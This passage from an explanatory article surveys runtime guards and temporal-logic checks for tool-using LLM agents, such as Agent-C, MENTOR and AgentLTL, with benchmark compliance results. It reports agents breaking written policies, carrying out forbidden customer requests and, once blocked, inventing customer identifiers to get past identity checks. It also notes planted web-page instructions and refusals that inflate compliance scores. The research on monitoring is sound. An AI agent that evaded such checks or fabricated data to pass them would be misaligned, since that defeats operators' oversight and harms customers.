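| 2 | get_order(5) → paid by card | refund(5, card) → done |
| 3 | refund(5, card) → done | find_customer(email) → customer 17 |

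In the compliant trace, the agent confirms the identity at step 1, before any refund. In the other trace, it violates the rule at step 2, and the later lookup can't undo the violation.

The rule is still too weak for a real shop, because an agent could confirm customer 17 and then refund an order that belongs to customer 18. The formula needs variables to link each refund to the customer who owns the order. Some rules also need numbers, so *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) allows basic statements that compare a count of calls or a total of tokens with a limit.

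An engineer can use such a formula in several ways:

- **Check a recorded trace.** The verdict concerns only that run.
- **Check each call before it runs.** A guard that blocks violations gives a guarantee for the model and the guard together, whatever the model writes.
- **Prove that no run of the model violates the formula.** Only this would be a statement about the model itself.

### How a guard decides

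A guard can translate the formula into an automaton that reads the trace. For the refund rule, the automaton has the states "not confirmed", "confirmed" and "violated". A successful lookup moves it from "not confirmed" to "confirmed", where it stays. A refund call in the state "not confirmed" would move it to "violated", so the guard blocks the call.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a guard called Agent-C. Its language replaces the LTL operators with predicates such as Before, After and Seq. A Before rule can require a successful lookup of the order's owner before every refund. Rules can also query the shop's database, for instance to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

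Before each call, Agent-C uses an automatic solver to check whether the trace so far, with the new call added, could still be part of a compliant run. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model has to write another. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows passes this check, and that every run that ends normally complies.

The solver allows an action if at least one possible continuation satisfies the rules, so an agent can still reach a dead end. Suppose it must confirm every reservation it makes, but may confirm only after an availability check returns "yes". Agent-C would allow the reservation because the check might succeed. If the check keeps returning "no", the run ends with an error and an unconfirmed reservation. The proof doesn't cover this case because it applies only to runs that end normally.

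Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use finite-trace LTL and model the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses results. In their example, an agent books business trips according to a written manual. For each route, the manual's rules become:

- (no booking) W (distance checked)
- G (distance under 500 km → G (no flight booked))
- F (booking confirmed)

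If the agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the check. Separate rules restrict the call's arguments. For instance, the agent can book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seats are available.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds variables to finite-trace LTL, so a formula can require the agent to process every number a tool has returned. It can score finished traces or check calls before they run. It checks "eventually" rules only in the final score, because a later call could still satisfy them. MENTOR instead prevents the agent from finishing while such a rule is unsatisfied, although in one benchmark it stops doing this after 25 calls.

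AgentLTL's published definitions are flawed because they evaluate a basic statement such as "search was called" on the whole trace rather than at one step. As a result, the formula "G (search → F cite)", which should require a citation after every search, is true even if the agent cites first and searches afterwards. The benchmark avoids this problem because its constraints use ready-made tests for the order of calls instead of temporal operators.

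### Compliance and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who wants help with an order or a flight. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Compliance is the share of runs that follow the written policy, and utility is the share that also complete the task:

| Model and domain | Compliance, no guard | Utility, no guard | Utility, Agent-C |
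|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

With Agent-C, compliance was 100 per cent in every case. This follows from the proof if the rules capture the policy, so utility is the more informative result. A run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure, so part of the gain in utility may come from correcting such runs. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, compliance rose by 29 percentage points but utility by only 5.

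For each domain, the researchers also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of the retail cases. With Agent-C, no model did so. The guard increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task by 44 per cent.

Elkoussy and Perez measure compliance as a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Each constraint has a weight, and the score is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to satisfied constraints. If the weights are 4, 3 and 1, a trace that violates only the heaviest constraint scores 0.5. Their benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, which require between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools.

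They compared two kinds of guard. "Block and warn" rejects a violating call but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft block" ends the run after repeated violations of the same constraint.

| Model | Score, no guard | Block and warn | Soft block | Correct answers, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% |
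| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% |

Agents' scores for compliance and correctness often differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 per cent of runs but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the full order of calls. These checks may be too strict, because they come from a single reference run, and a different order that works equally well counts as a violation.

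The score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez used it in the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half the reward was based on compliance, and the other half on correct answers and similarity to the reference run. The model's share of correct answers rose from 13 to 57 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the compliance score.

For MENTOR, Anand and colleagues count a task only if the agent succeeds in all five of five runs. These are the results for two commercial models on four sets of 43 to 57 tasks:

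| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no guard | With MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, no guard | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

All eight results improved, but the standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The benchmark's own evaluator determines which runs comply, a harder test than checking MENTOR against its own formulas. Errors in those formulas therefore lower the guard's scores, which helps explain why the results stay well below 100 per cent.

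Much of the benefit seems to come from the advice. On a task where the manual required economy class, AgentSpec, an earlier guard, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative. In 5 of those runs, the agent never booked a flight.

Other evidence on blocking is less favourable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a guard stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe calls, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. That study used two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding, and of the claim that guards achieve full compliance, as very low.

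### Proofs about all runs

Agent-C, AgentLTL and MENTOR don't prove a temporal property of the language model. The model may propose a forbidden call at any time, and the call would run without the guard.

In the survey, 15 of the 38 studies check plans or workflows before they run, 8 check actions during the run and 6 examine finished traces. The other 9 don't fit this division. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies.

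If a fixed workflow limits what an agent can do next, checks before the run can cover every possible output of the model. The tool AgentProof represents the workflow as a graph. If every path to "refund" passes through "confirm identity", the identity check always comes before the refund, whatever the model writes. Of 18 workflows tested, 55 per cent failed a rule that required human approval. The method doesn't apply to agents that choose their next step freely, as most deployed agents do.

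Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, prove temporal properties of a language model's choices, but only in small environments with known rules, including a four-by-four version of Frozen Lake. Their tool describes the current state to the model in words, asks for an action and records every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. A standard program then calculates the exact probability of an event, such as a taxi ever running out of fuel.

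This works because the network receives only a finite number of inputs, as in Bak and Tran's rounded ACAS Xu system. The model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the researchers fix the random seed. It also gets no record of earlier steps. A proof therefore covers one model, one prompt wording and one seed, and an agent that talks to customers meets none of these conditions.

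In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), the same researchers examine text generation, where each step adds a token, usually a word or part of one. From one starting text, their tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step, for example the top three or enough to cover 90 per cent of the probability. It groups all other continuations into a single "rest" state. The tool can then compute properties such as the probability that biased text appears within a given number of tokens, and the result is exact for the continuations it explores.

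The unexplored part grows quickly with the number of steps. If the tool covers exactly 90 per cent of the probability at each step, it covers only about 35 per cent of the total after ten steps. Finding no biased text there would not rule it out in the other 65 per cent.

### Requirements that tool calls don't capture

Formulas over tool calls can't capture what a text means. MENTOR therefore uses another language model, the labeler, to turn the task description and free-text results into fixed labels. If the labeler misreads a distance or an urgent reason, the guard works from false information even if the formula is correct. Anand and colleagues argue that labelling is easy for modern models, and they trained a small one to match a commercial model. They acknowledge that the labelling step still adds variability.

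They also state that MENTOR can't check what an agent tells a person, because it acts only on tool calls. Agent-C has a related gap. Its tests included an extra tool that records a customer's approval, and a rule can require this record before a cancellation, but the record alone doesn't show that the customer agreed.

AgentLTL can require that every name or number in an answer appear in an earlier tool result. A refusal contains no names or numbers, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the improvement for the larger models came from refusals, which they list as a limitation.

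A rule also covers only the procedures its author foresaw. A ban on early refunds doesn't stop an agent from issuing a gift card with another tool. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that experts have to write the constraints and that a fixed set can't adapt when a result makes a step unnecessary. They leave for future work constraints that change during a run.

Language models can reduce the work of writing rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text, and in one test they gave the same compliance and utility as the hand-written rules. MENTOR has one model write the formulas and another write example traces with verdicts, then revises both until the formulas and verdicts agree. They could still agree wrongly if both models misread the manual in the same way. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement is not proof, but expect the method to become more reliable as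 models improve.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that an expressive specification language is not enough for useful monitoring, because the contents of the trace matter just as much. For instance, if the trace doesn't record where an instruction came from, no formula can distinguish a customer's request from text planted in a web page.

A trace can comply with every rule and still serve a bad end, as when a fraudster passes the identity check with stolen details and the agent then helps with the fraud. Elkoussy and Perez similarly note that a high compliance score doesn't make a harmful procedure safe. They recommend that experts review the constraints and treat the score as one signal among several. They also warn that blocking an agent halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm, so some violations may call for undoing earlier steps or asking a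 person.
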